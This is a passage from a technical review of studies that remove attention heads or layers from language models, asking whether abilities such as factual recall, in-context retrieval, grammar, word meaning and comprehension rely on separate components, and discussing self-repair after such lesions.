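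$$\frac{4 \times 25 + 2 \times 50}{6} \approx 33.3\%$$

The full model scored 68.5%, about 35 points above this level, while the pruned model was less than 6 points above it. Pruning had therefore removed about five sixths of the margin before the two heads were changed. MMLU could fall by 41 points, but the knowledge average could fall by only 6. The flat average suggests that the two heads contributed nothing to the knowledge that remained, but it doesn't show much about how important they are to an intact model's knowledge.

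### Removing the same kind of head from an intact model

Bick and colleagues also removed heads from models that still had all their layers. In one test, the prompt listed pairs such as "scallops:84" and then asked for the value paired with one key, a value the model could not have known in advance. With 20 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 85.6% of the time. Removing the gather head lowered this to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%. The aggregate head mattered more as the list grew longer. These losses are much smaller than the collapse in the pruned model, presumably because the intact model has other heads that can do the same thing.

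They then ranked all heads by how much removing each one damaged this lookup task, and removed up to 30 of the highest-ranked. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Heads removed | MMLU | GSM8K (school maths) | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 60.3 | 28.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30 | 29.9 | 5.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 38.7 | 7.8 | 64.4 |

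Here the intact models scored well above chance on the knowledge tasks, so their scores could have fallen a long way. The smaller model lost 86% of its margin above chance on MMLU and 9% on the knowledge tasks. The larger model lost 68% and 12%, respectively. This is a much better single dissociation than the one in the pruned model.

The paper gives no figures for removing random heads. This omission matters most for GSM8K, where almost any damage adds up over a chain of steps. The ranking is also puzzling, because the published list of the 50 most damaging heads in Llama-3.1-8B includes neither L16H22 nor L17H24, although a fall to 62% would have placed the aggregate head sixth. A difference in how the two experiments scored answers might explain this.

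Comparing two versions of ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, is more informative because both use the same questions. In the standard version, the model scores the text of each option, while in the conversational version it has to write out its answer. Removing 30 heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the standard score from 54.9% to 47.9% and the conversational score from 84.3% to 53.6%. If guessing earns 25% on both, the model lost about a quarter of its margin over guessing on the standard version and half on the conversational one. If the removal had erased knowledge, both versions should have lost about the same share of that margin.

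MMLU is therefore a poor control task for an experiment on retrieval, at least when the model answers with a letter. Direct answers to MMLU survived in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, but that experiment removed heads that copy words from a needle. Bick and colleagues removed heads that matter for looking up a value, so the two methods may well identify different parts of the mechanism for using a prompt.

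### Removing late layers

Pruning layers also had the opposite effect to removing 30 heads from the intact model. As Bick and colleagues deleted layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, its knowledge scores fell steadily, while its MMLU score stayed level until they reached the layer that contains the aggregate head.

| State of Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU (%) | Knowledge tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 68.1 | 68.5 |
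| 30 lookup heads removed | 38.7 | 64.4 |
| Pruned to 18 layers, gather and aggregate heads kept | 66.3 | 39.1 |

The head lesion and the layer lesion form a double dissociation in the formal sense, which does not require the two lesions to be of the same kind. The model scores at least 25 points higher with the head lesion on one measure and with the layer lesion on the other, so a single shared resource cannot explain both results.

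It is harder to say which abilities the lesions separate. Nothing in an MMLU prompt indicates which option is right, so a model that could retrieve letters perfectly but had lost its knowledge would score 25%. The pruned model scored 66%, so it must have kept a great deal of knowledge. Bick and colleagues conclude that MMLU requires only limited knowledge. Another explanation is that the model kept the facts but lost the late layers it needs to turn them into sensible probabilities for whole phrases. If so, the lesions separate choosing a letter from judging a text, and both tasks depend on stored facts. Testing the pruned model on the same MMLU questions in both formats, by letter and by the full text of each answer, would help decide between the two explanations.

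The lesions also differ greatly in size. Deleting 14 layers removes nearly half the model, including its feed-forward networks. Bick and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated the experiment with the feed-forward networks left in place. That version counts as a head lesion because it removes only attention, but across all of the last 14 layers it removes 448 heads. The result shows that attention in the late layers matters for the knowledge scores, without identifying a specific set of heads for recall.

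### Memory heads and context heads

Other researchers have looked for recall heads by using prompts that contradict what a model has memorized. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model could answer "Warsaw" from memory or "London" from the prompt. They created 62,992 such prompts by pairing every country with every other country's capital.

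They calculated how far each head's output favoured one city over the other, and found some heads that consistently favoured the memorised city and others that consistently favoured the city in the prompt. From the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, they chose one memory head (layer 15, head 7) and one in-context head (layer 19, head 14). They then multiplied the chosen head's value vectors by a constant. A constant of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's contribution, and a negative number reverses it. Multiplying the memory head's value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 88% and cut the share of memorised answers to 4%.

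Making the model answer from memory rather than from the text was harder, and the method did not always work on other material. Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it, so the 88% doesn't measure how much the model depends on that head.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed larger sets of heads from eight models. To score a head, they ran the prompt again with the false capital replaced by a marker for an unknown word. They inserted the head's output from this second run into the original run, held all the other heads fixed, and measured how the model's preference between the two answers changed. Then they zeroed the heads that worked most strongly against the answer they wanted. The table shows how often, in per cent, three of the models answered from memory and from the prompt.

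| Model | Intact | Context heads removed | Memory heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 / 40.8 | 97.9 / 0.6 | 27.5 / 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 / 62.5 | 93.3 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 99.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.3 / 53.7 | 98.1 / 1.2 | 1.6 / 97.4 |

The two numbers in each cell add up to nearly 100, so they are practically one measurement of the model's preference. A lesion that makes "Warsaw" rarer therefore makes "London" more common, which can look like a perfect double dissociation even if the model can still recall the capital. Suppose an intact model gives Warsaw a score of 10, London 9 and every other city at most 5. If a lesion takes 3 points from Warsaw, the model answers London, and its rate of answering from memory drops to zero. Without the false sentence, though, London would fall back to the level of the other cities and Warsaw would still win with 7, so the damaged model can recall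 the capital when the text doesn't suggest another answer.

The reverse dissociation also requires showing that removing memory heads impairs recall, which means asking the model questions with no text. Jin and colleagues report no such test, and they acknowledge that they have not explored how the pruning affects the models' original capabilities. They did test the use of a text in a more natural setting, with 1,000 real search questions and five retrieved passages for each. Removing a small number of heads that worked against the context improved the answers by 6.2% on average, which suggests that models can still read from a text after losing memory heads.

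Their experiments also show why a question with a truthful text attached cannot test recall. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time. Blocking the flow of information from different words indicated that the model was copying the true answer from the prompt, although it had earlier recalled the same fact from memory.

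### Tests with and without a text

The most direct search for heads that serve recall comes from Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*. They asked models questions in two settings. In the open-book setting, the prompt included a passage, sometimes one altered to give a false answer. In the closed-book setting, the model had only the question. They traced each answer back through the network with an attribution method, which divides the final score of the answer among the components that contributed to it. A head's score is

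$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\big[R^h(y_{\text{text}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\big[R^h(y_{\text{memory}})\big]$$

where $R^h(y)$ is the head's total positive contribution to answer *y*. The average on the left covers questions the model answered from an altered passage, and the one on the right covers questions it answered correctly from memory. A head that contributes 0.9 in the open-book setting and 0.2 in the closed-book setting scores 0.7. The 100 heads with the highest scores became the in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest became the parametric heads.

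This design meets several requirements for a convincing double dissociation. The two sets of heads are the same size and cannot overlap, since they come from opposite ends of one ranking. Kahardipraja and colleagues chose the heads using one collection of questions and repeated the tests on another, TriviaQA. They also tried removing random heads, and this barely affected the answers.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the in-context heads clearly hurt open-book answers, and removing the parametric heads hurt closed-book answers most. Across both settings and the question datasets, removing 20 heads lowered performance by 14 to 64%, and removing all 100 lowered it by 44 to 69%. The losses on TriviaQA show that the heads matter for more than the questions used to select them.

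These are the best candidates so far for the missing half of the dissociation. Long prompts are more easily disrupted than short ones, which may have affected the LOCOS experiments, but this cannot explain a lesion that hurts the short closed-book questions most.

It is clearer that both sets of heads matter than that the two abilities separate cleanly. The ranges quoted above describe the losses the researchers expected, but a double dissociation depends just as much on how far each removal affects the other ability. Open-book questions allow a fair comparison of the two damaged models only when the passage has been altered. If the passage is truthful, a model without its in-context heads can still answer from memory, and a model without its parametric heads can read the answer from the text.

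The drop in closed-book performance also needs a control that covers other abilities. Removing 100 heads that help to answer trivia questions might also damage grammar, arithmetic or the ability to follow the instruction to answer briefly. Comparing this with the removal of 100 random heads shows that the drop doesn't come from the number of heads alone, but it doesn't show that the drop is specific to facts.

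### When random heads hurt recall more

If no small set of heads were especially important for recall, removing almost any heads should hurt it gradually. Results along these lines appear in work by Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, which put the removal of retrieval heads to practical use. DeCoRe runs a model twice, once intact and once without its retrieval heads. It then favours the words that the intact model finds more likely than the damaged one does:

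$$p(x) \propto \exp\big[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{intact}}(x) - \alpha \log p_{\text{damaged}}(x)\big]$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and can grow with the model's uncertainty about the next word. Suppose the intact model gives two words 50% each, while the damaged model gives them 20% and 80%. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction raises the first word, which depends on the retrieval heads, to 80%.

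In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised accuracy by about 5.5 points on NQ-Swap, where the answer counted as correct is a false one given in the text. On closed-book TriviaQA, a version with a fixed $\alpha$ raised accuracy by less than half a point. The outputs of the intact and damaged models evidently differ much more when the answer is in the text.

To check their assumption, the researchers also measured how the damaged model performed on its own. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

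| Test | Source of the answer | Intact | 100 retrieval heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with a document | Text or memory | 69.7 | 56.6 | 66.5 |
| NQ-Swap | Text only | 60.6 | 39.0 | 54.7 |
| TriviaQA | Memory | 56.6 | 52.6 | 47.0 |
| Natural Questions, no document | Memory | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.0 |
| PopQA | Memory | 26.6 | 23.3 | 24.1 |

Removing just ten retrieval heads lowered the model's NQ-Swap score from 60.6% to 42.9%, but its TriviaQA score only from 56.6% to 55.8%. This is another single dissociation, and the same model answered both kinds of question.

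The columns for 100 heads come close to a crossed result. Removing retrieval heads did more harm than removing random heads when the answer was in the text, and less harm on two of the three memory tests. On the third, PopQA, it did more harm. The difference on the memory tests is within the noise, since the TriviaQA score varied by about 5 points depending on which random heads were removed.

Some of the random sets may also have included a universal head, whose removal would damage recall along with everything else. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads would make this less likely.

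*DeCoRe* concludes, more cautiously, that factual recall depends on a broader mechanism than retrieval does. This conclusion fits the gradual decline, and it does not conflict with the results for parametric heads, because 100 heads chosen at random from a model with 1,024 would include only about ten of any given set of 100 heads.

### Recalling a fact or recognising the task

When removing heads makes a model fail a question about capitals, the model may have lost track of the task rather than the fact. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Shenran Wang, Timothy Tse and Jian Zhu looked for function vector heads on two kinds of few-shot task. The 17 parametric tasks included naming a country's capital and translating a word, while the 16 contextual tasks included judging the sentiment of a text and detecting hate speech. The models had about a billion parameters. Some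 were transformers, and others had designs that replace some or all of the attention.

In every model except Mamba-1.4B, which has no attention heads, the best heads for parametric tasks overlapped little with the best heads for contextual tasks. For parametric tasks, adding the average outputs of the function vector heads to a prompt without examples clearly improved the answers. For contextual tasks, the effects were smaller and less consistent, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B adding the outputs made performance worse.

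The two lists of heads differ, but this does not establish a double dissociation, because the researchers tested each list on the kind of task it came from and report no test of either list on the other kind. The contextual list was also a weak candidate for a selective lesion, since its heads had only a modest effect on contextual tasks.

The two categories also differ from recall and retrieval as the needle tests define them. The parametric tasks include capitalising a word, which requires no fact about the world. Judging a review requires the model to read the text, but the word "positive" does not appear in it. Removing function vector heads from a model that is naming capitals may leave its knowledge of the capitals intact and remove only the instruction to name one. A fair test of recall would state the question in full, so that the model doesn't have to infer the task from examples.

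### Where the facts are

Many researchers think language models store facts mainly in their feed-forward networks. If so, there may be no set of attention heads that holds a model's knowledge. A search for heads whose removal stops a model from recalling facts, but still lets it find answers in the text, could then fail even though the two abilities are separate.

On the usual account, a language model answers a question such as "What is the capital of France?" in two steps. In the early layers, feed-forward networks add information about France to the vector at the word "France". In later layers, attention heads carry the relevant part of that information to the final position, where the model produces the answer.

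Jin and colleagues found support for both steps in GPT-2 XL. They zeroed the output of one kind of component in several neighbouring layers at a time. Zeroing the early feed-forward networks strongly affected the prediction, while zeroing the late ones made little or no difference. Attention in the middle and late layers was crucial at the final position. When they translated each component's output directly into words, the late attention blocks produced the final answer far more often than the feed-forward networks did.

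Other findings fit this account but do not test it directly. Knowledge scores decline gradually as layers are removed, as one would expect if facts are spread over many layers. Removing either the heads that LOCOS ranks lowest or those it ranks highest preserves recall, so Gema and colleagues found no recall heads at either end of their ranking.

Removing 100 parametric heads does far more harm than removing 100 random ones. The harm should be about equal if knowledge were spread evenly and heads only moved it around in interchangeable ways. Kahardipraja and colleagues go further and describe these heads as storing knowledge about how things are related. This is possible in principle, since training could shape a head's output-value circuit to turn "France" into "Paris".

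Ablation cannot show whether a head stores knowledge or only carries it from elsewhere, because removing the head would stop either. If all facts about capitals reached the final position through five heads, removing those heads would stop the model from recalling capitals even though every fact was still in the feed-forward networks. Removing them would still be a valid lesion for a double dissociation, because that claim concerns which heads an ability needs, not where the knowledge is stored.

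Removing feed-forward networks instead would probably not separate the two abilities any better. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, zeroing the early ones also disrupted answers that the model took from the prompt. This makes sense because a model must work out what the words in a passage mean before it can retrieve anything from them.

To test whether the parametric heads store facts, researchers would have to examine the vector at "France" in an intact model, just before those heads read it. If a simple classifier trained on other countries can already identify "Paris" from that vector, the heads are probably moving a fact that earlier layers supplied. If the classifier can identify the capital only after a head's output-value matrix has transformed the vector, that head is contributing part of the fact.

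## Tests on grammar, word meaning, comprehension and reasoning

Almost every language task needs some grammar and some comprehension, so these abilities are harder to isolate than copying or recall. An experimenter who removes the heads that copy random strings can check whether the model still translates, but few tasks can serve as a control after removing heads that support grammar, because a model would have to be able to do them without grammar.

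### A search for two kinds of aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out grammatical words, but they understand language relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little meaning, and they understand others poorly. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, from October 2026, describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a language model produce each kind of speech.

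The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. AphasiaBank, a database of speech from people with and without aphasia, contains transcripts of people responding to the same two requests. They trained a classifier on 2,584 of these transcripts and 259 broken outputs from language models. The classifier gives any text a probability for each of five classes: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a combined class for two other aphasias, and machine failures such as endless loops or stray brackets.

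The search for a Broca-like lesion has three steps.

1. Zero one head at a time, let the damaged model answer the request, and rank the heads by how probable the classifier then finds Broca's aphasia.
2. Remove the top head, then the top two, then the top three, and continue until that probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Put heads back, singly or in batches, as long as the probability stays above 0.5. When the search finishes, restoring any one of the remaining heads would bring it to 0.5 or below.

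The search covered 66 settings, which combined 11 models, two requests and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia). It reached its target in 54 of them: all 22 for any aphasia, 15 of 22 for Broca's and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. In the other 12, the models produced machine failures.

Removing 101 heads from Llama-2-13B-chat reduced its Cinderella story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", which the classifier labelled Broca's aphasia with a probability of 0.89. Removing a different set of 109 heads produced a story that began "tours and tours, but I can'dough", which the classifier labelled Wernicke's aphasia with a probability of 0.79.

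Human experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels for damaged models' answers, but some labels are doubtful. With 13 heads removed, Pythia-6.9B responded to the sandwich prompt with "You have to ask for it!" The classifier labelled this Broca-like, perhaps because it is short, although it is a complete and grammatical sentence. The classifier was also poor at recognising Wernicke's aphasia in people. It correctly labelled 42 of 92 Wernicke's transcripts that it had not seen in training, and assigned 35 of the others to the combined class.

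### A crossed result on one prompt

In Llama-2-13B-chat, two lesions of similar size produce two different disorders on the Cinderella request. This resembles a double dissociation, but the search kept each lesion because it produced the intended label for that one answer, so this pattern was close to guaranteed wherever both searches succeeded.

The two labels are also not independent, because the classifier's probabilities add up to one. An answer that becomes very Broca-like therefore cannot also be very Wernicke-like. The same problem affected the experiments in which a model had to choose between a memorised capital and a false one in the prompt.

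For a fairer test on new prompts, the researchers gave each damaged model the other of the two requests and five more, such as describing a first job or a happy childhood memory. Of the 184 answers from models with Broca or Wernicke lesions that the classifier could score, only one showed the targeted type. It was an answer about a first job from Pythia-2.8B with a Wernicke lesion.

The damage itself did carry over to the new answers. Another language model counted signs of aphasia in them and found a median of 2.7 out of 19, compared with 0 for the intact models. On 15 short questions that tested comprehension and repetition, the median score fell from 8.5 to 4. The lesions also lowered the probability that the models assigned to the right answers on MMLU questions, typically to about 41% of its former value. Every lesion in the two Llama-2 models reduced accuracy on world history from around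 70% to between 20% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The Broca and Wernicke lesions also shared many heads. For the same model and request, they shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. Across all 13 pairs, they shared 517 heads, while random choice would have given about 165. Part of this overlap comes from the search, which adds heads in layer order when removing them one at a time makes no difference to the answer. Excluding these heads, the lesions still shared 383, compared with 156 expected by chance.

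One pair of lesions in Qwen3.5-4B accounted for 220 of the 517 shared heads. The Broca lesion removed 372 heads, including all but eight of the 228 in the Wernicke lesion. It was therefore nearly the same as the Wernicke lesion with another 152 heads removed.

The difference between the Broca and Wernicke types may partly reflect how badly the model is damaged, with moderate damage leaving fluent nonsense and heavier damage leaving fragments. The published scores for individual lesions fit this explanation. In 11 of the 13 pairs, the Broca lesion lowered the probability of correct MMLU answers more than the Wernicke lesion did, although the difference was negligible in one of those 11.

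The results on the short questions were also the opposite of the clinical pattern. People with Broca's aphasia generally understand more than people with Wernicke's, but the models with Broca lesions answered fewer questions correctly than their Wernicke counterparts in nine pairs and more in only two. This is only rough evidence, because each model was asked just 15 questions, a third of them on repetition.

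The lesions also did not identify heads whose removal consistently produces one type. The researchers compared lesions for the same target on the two requests in nine cases. The lesions shared some heads in seven cases, but removing only the shared heads never produced the target. Removing all the heads in both lesions produced it on both requests in just one case. Most of the other combined lesions made the models fail like broken machines on both requests.

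A second experiment did separate the two types of aphasia on new prompts, without removing any heads. The researchers averaged a model's internal vectors over transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the result to the residual stream while the model wrote. They did the same for Wernicke's aphasia, and two experts labelled the answers. The table counts an answer if at least one expert gave it the label.

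| Vector added | Labelled Broca-like | Labelled Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Broca | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

This crossed pattern is much stronger evidence than the lesion results that models represent the two styles of speech differently. But a model can imitate a patient's speech without losing any ability, so the pattern does not show that grammar and meaning depend on different heads. To test that with lesions, researchers would need to score the model's answers to new prompts separately for grammar and meaning.

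### Heads that follow grammatical links

Other researchers start with heads whose attention matches the grammar of a sentence. In "He sat on the chair", grammarians link "chair" to "sat" and "on" to "chair". Some heads attend from "chair" to "sat", which are directly linked, while others attend from "on" to "sat", which are two links apart.

Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, ranked the heads of three models by how often their strongest attention matched each pattern. They then flattened the attention of the top 10%. A flattened head keeps its usual attention to the first token, because many heads attend to that token by default, and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens up to the current one. If the first token normally gets a weight of $\alpha_i$ at position *i*, counting from zero,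 each of the others gets

$$\frac{1-\alpha_i}{i}$$

Two tests measured the effect of removing attention heads. In BLiMP, the model has to prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair. In LAMBADA, it has to predict the last word of a passage, which requires broad context. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-2 XL lost on each test.

| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for the single link | 1.35 | 4.70 |
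| Top 10% for the two-link path | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

Flattening the same number of random heads did less harm in every case, so the model uses these heads. But they are not specific to grammar, since flattening them also made the model far worse at predicting the last word of a passage, which LAMBADA tests. The two drops are hard to compare because random guessing scores 50% on BLiMP, the grammar test, and almost nothing on LAMBADA.

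These results do not show a double dissociation either, because the heads for the two-link path matter more on both tests, as one would expect if they simply did more of the same work. Sashida and colleagues were testing whether models use both kinds of link and did not look for a double dissociation between grammar and another ability. Their closest result to a selective loss was in Llama-3-8B, where removing the targeted heads still hurt performance on BLiMP more than removing random heads, but the difference was smaller on LAMBADA.

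Evidence for heads with narrower grammatical roles is also mixed. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) examined heads that attend from a verb to its subject. Intervening on these heads affected grammatical predictions significantly more than intervening on random heads, but only on one of two measures. The experiment tested the heads only on grammar, so it could not have produced a crossed result.

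One reason for such weak effects may be that grammar depends on many components. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) zeroed heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time while a model transformed the structure of sentences. Several heads contributed to each transformation, and none was a bottleneck. The feed-forward blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%, so removing only heads would leave in place the blocks that contributed most.

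*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) tested whether syntax and meaning could each be removed without affecting the other, but it removed parts of a sentence's internal vector instead of heads. The separation was clear in only one direction. Removing the part associated with meaning had little effect on how similar the model's vectors were for sentences with the same syntax, but removing the part associated with syntax also affected similarity in meaning. This is probably because syntax includes information that helps determine what a sentence means, such as where each noun stands relative to the verb.

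### Heads that settle what a word means

The word "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". Pamela Rivière and Sean Trott used such phrases in *Start Making Sense(s)* to study how models determine the meaning of an ambiguous word. They measured the distance between a model's vectors for the same word in two sentences, and compared these distances with people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

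Their score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in human ratings that the distances explain. It was 0.15 for Pythia-14M and 0.52 for Pythia-410M, compared with 0.64 for human raters. They also tracked both models through training and looked for heads whose attention to the preceding word, such as "marinated", grew as the score improved.

Pythia-14M has two such heads in layer 3. Zeroing the matrices that determine where these heads attend makes them attend equally to all available tokens. Across training, this lowered $R^2$ by about 0.03 more than doing the same to control heads in layer 3, a difference of about a fifth of the intact model's score. One of the two heads mattered more early in training and the other mattered more later, so the same lesion can have different effects on different checkpoints of the same model.

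In Pythia-410M, the experimenters treated six of the 384 heads the same way. The extra drop averaged only 0.001 across layers, and the layer that best matched the human ratings showed none. Other heads may serve the same function in this larger model.

One of the important heads in Pythia-14M seems to do something simpler than work out which meaning of a word applies. In the altered phrase "friendly sort of lamb", the head mostly attended to "of", the word just before "lamb". A head that attends to the previous word could help with many tasks, including the induction algorithm. Rivière and Trott leave open whether their heads are also needed for unambiguous words, as in "marinated pork". They did not look for a double dissociation, and the experiment cannot show even a single one because they did not score another ability.

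*Reading Without a Reader* paired a head removal with a control for word form rather than meaning. Zeroing the strongest induction head in Pythia-160M clearly impaired copying, but real words remained much easier for the model to predict than impossible letter strings. The gap between them barely changed, from 4.32 to 4.36 bits per byte.

This looks like a single dissociation, but the control is weak. The tokenizer splits impossible strings into many more tokens, so even the untrained model showed a gap of 5.88 before correction for this. Because the score is high without training, it provides little evidence about whether an ability survived. The corrected gap, which grew from 1.48 to 1.85 during training, would have been a better control.

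### Facts that change with time

Some facts, such as who leads a country, hold only for a limited time. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) attributes the recall of such facts to a few "temporal heads". Its control tasks covered timeless facts, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh or the value of a Roman numeral, and general questions from TriviaQA and maths. Each cell gives the score before and after zeroing the heads.

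| Model | Temporal heads | Timeless facts | TriviaQA | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 | 45.4 → 45.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-chat | 1 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 | 77.0 → 77.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 | 80.8 → 81.2 |

The control scores barely change, but removing one or two heads from a model with about a thousand rarely affects anything. The evidence for temporal heads therefore depends on whether zeroing them harms time-specific facts clearly more than zeroing single random heads does. Even if it does, this would show only a single dissociation.

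In November 2026, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* introduced a design that comes closer to this. It ranks the heads, then takes relation-sensitive heads, which respond to what the question asks about a subject, from one end of the ranking and time-sensitive heads from the other. The two sets contain equal numbers of heads from each layer. Randomly chosen control heads match the relation-sensitive heads by layer and, as closely as possible, by the usual size of their contribution. The selection and the test use different facts.

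These precautions address several common weaknesses in studies that remove heads. To look for a crossed result, researchers would have to measure how each lesion affects accuracy on the relation and on the time separately.

### Content and structure in everyday reasoning

If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali, but people often get this wrong. They do better when the object is a distant city, although the reasoning is the same. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models problems like this and found that the models tended to make the same errors as the people.

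They then looked for heads that respond to a problem's content and heads that respond to its structure. For each problem, they wrote three versions that changed the content, such as "mountain" for "painting", and three that changed the relation, such as "south" for "north". They patched in a head's output from each version and measured how much the model's preference between the two possible answers changed. A head is content-sensitive if changing the content has more effect, and abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation does.

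In the main ablations, on Gemma-4-12B, zeroing even a few of the top content-sensitive heads made the model's answers less like people's. Zeroing the top abstraction-sensitive heads reduced this similarity less than zeroing random heads did, averaged over five random draws. Content-sensitive heads also mattered more when Studdiford and Lupyan combined the results for 15 models, and on a new set of problems that varied only the object.

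This is a difference between two lesions on one measure. The content-sensitive lesion also harmed accuracy more, so the results do not show a double dissociation, which the study did not seek. Showing one would require a measure that depends more on the abstraction-sensitive heads. One candidate is whether the model changes its answer appropriately when "north" becomes "south".

The position of the heads may explain part of the difference. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where removing a head can disrupt all the later ones, while the random heads could come from any layer. If abstraction-sensitive heads are mostly in later layers, their position would also help explain why removing them did less harm than removing random heads. Comparing each type with random heads from the same layers would test this explanation.

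The intact Gemma-4-12B was right only 61% of the time with two options per problem, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

### Comprehension and production

Some brain injuries destroy the ability to read but spare writing, and others do the reverse. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Diego Saldaña Ulloa looked for a similar split in language models. The study counted a model as comprehending a word form if it gave the correct form a higher probability than one competitor, and as producing the form if it wrote that form when always choosing the most probable token.

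For single-token forms, these definitions rule out a double dissociation, whichever heads are removed. If a model writes the right token, that token must be more probable than every other one, including the competitor. A model can therefore comprehend a form without producing it, but not the reverse.

Saldaña Ulloa then tried graded scores, which can fall by different amounts even when success on one task implies success on the other. The experiment removed one head, attention block or feed-forward block at a time. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the log-probabilities of the right form, the competitor and the model's most probable token, the scores are

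$$\text{comprehension} = a - b, \qquad \text{production} = a - c$$

In the three models tested, components whose removal hurt comprehension more also tended to hurt production more, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.48 among lesions of similar severity. However, comprehension is scored as *a* − *b* and production as *a* − *c*, so a lesion that lowers only *a* lowers both scores by the same amount. Changes in *a* alone accounted for 96% of the variation in damage to production and 57% of the variation in damage to comprehension. With *a* removed from both formulas, the correlation fell to 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance.

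To find selective lesions, Saldaña Ulloa also calculated how much more each removal harmed one score than the other. This required putting both scores on a common scale, but a few removals did far more damage than the rest. In GPT-2, the largest loss of production was more than 100 times the median loss. As a result, under three different scaling methods, the calculated difference mostly reflected overall damage, and the most destructive lesions were labelled selective.

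Ranking the losses instead of using their size removed this problem, but even a perfectly selective lesion could then hardly have stood out from chance. The difference between two ranks cannot exceed 1 on the scale used, and chance alone produced differences of up to 0.96 among the hundreds of components.

Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the measure of selectivity and the evidence that comprehension and production fail together. The study therefore looked for a crossed result, in which removing some heads harms comprehension more and removing others harms production more, but found no valid way to test for one. It concludes that no two scores based on a model's output can separate comprehension from production, because both scores come from the same distribution over next tokens.

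That conclusion is probably too broad. The crossed result for token heads and concept heads also came from next-token predictions, but translation and nonsense copying used different prompts with different right answers. A test could similarly measure comprehension with questions about a passage and production with a separate writing task. The scores would then no longer share a term, although both tasks would still need some of the same grammar and vocabulary.

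## Why a selective loss may not reveal a separate part

Suppose a model loses five heads and can no longer copy random strings, although it still translates well. The experiment supports the claim that the rest of the model can translate without those heads but cannot copy, which is narrower than the claim that the heads do the copying and play no part in translation. Other components may have taken over some of the heads' work in translation after they were removed. A network can also lose one ability and keep another even when no part of it serves only one of them.

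### How later layers make up for a loss

In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind noticed that removing an attention layer often did less harm than the layer's output suggested. *The Hydra Effect* attributes this to self-repair by later layers. The experiment tested a seven-billion-parameter model's recall of facts stored in its parameters, using 1,209 prompts on subjects such as the sport Honus Wagner played.

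1. Take the output of one attention layer in the intact model and calculate how many points it adds directly to the score of the model's preferred answer.
2. Replace that output with the layer's output on other prompts, and measure how far the answer's final score falls.
3. Repeat step 1 for the later layers of the damaged model, and compare their contributions with those in the intact model.

For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the preferred answer's score by less than the layer had directly added. The drop should have been at least that large, because later layers that rely on the removed one should also work less well. In one example, removing the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest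 in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to cope with losing components through dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. The model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head adds 0.5 directly and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

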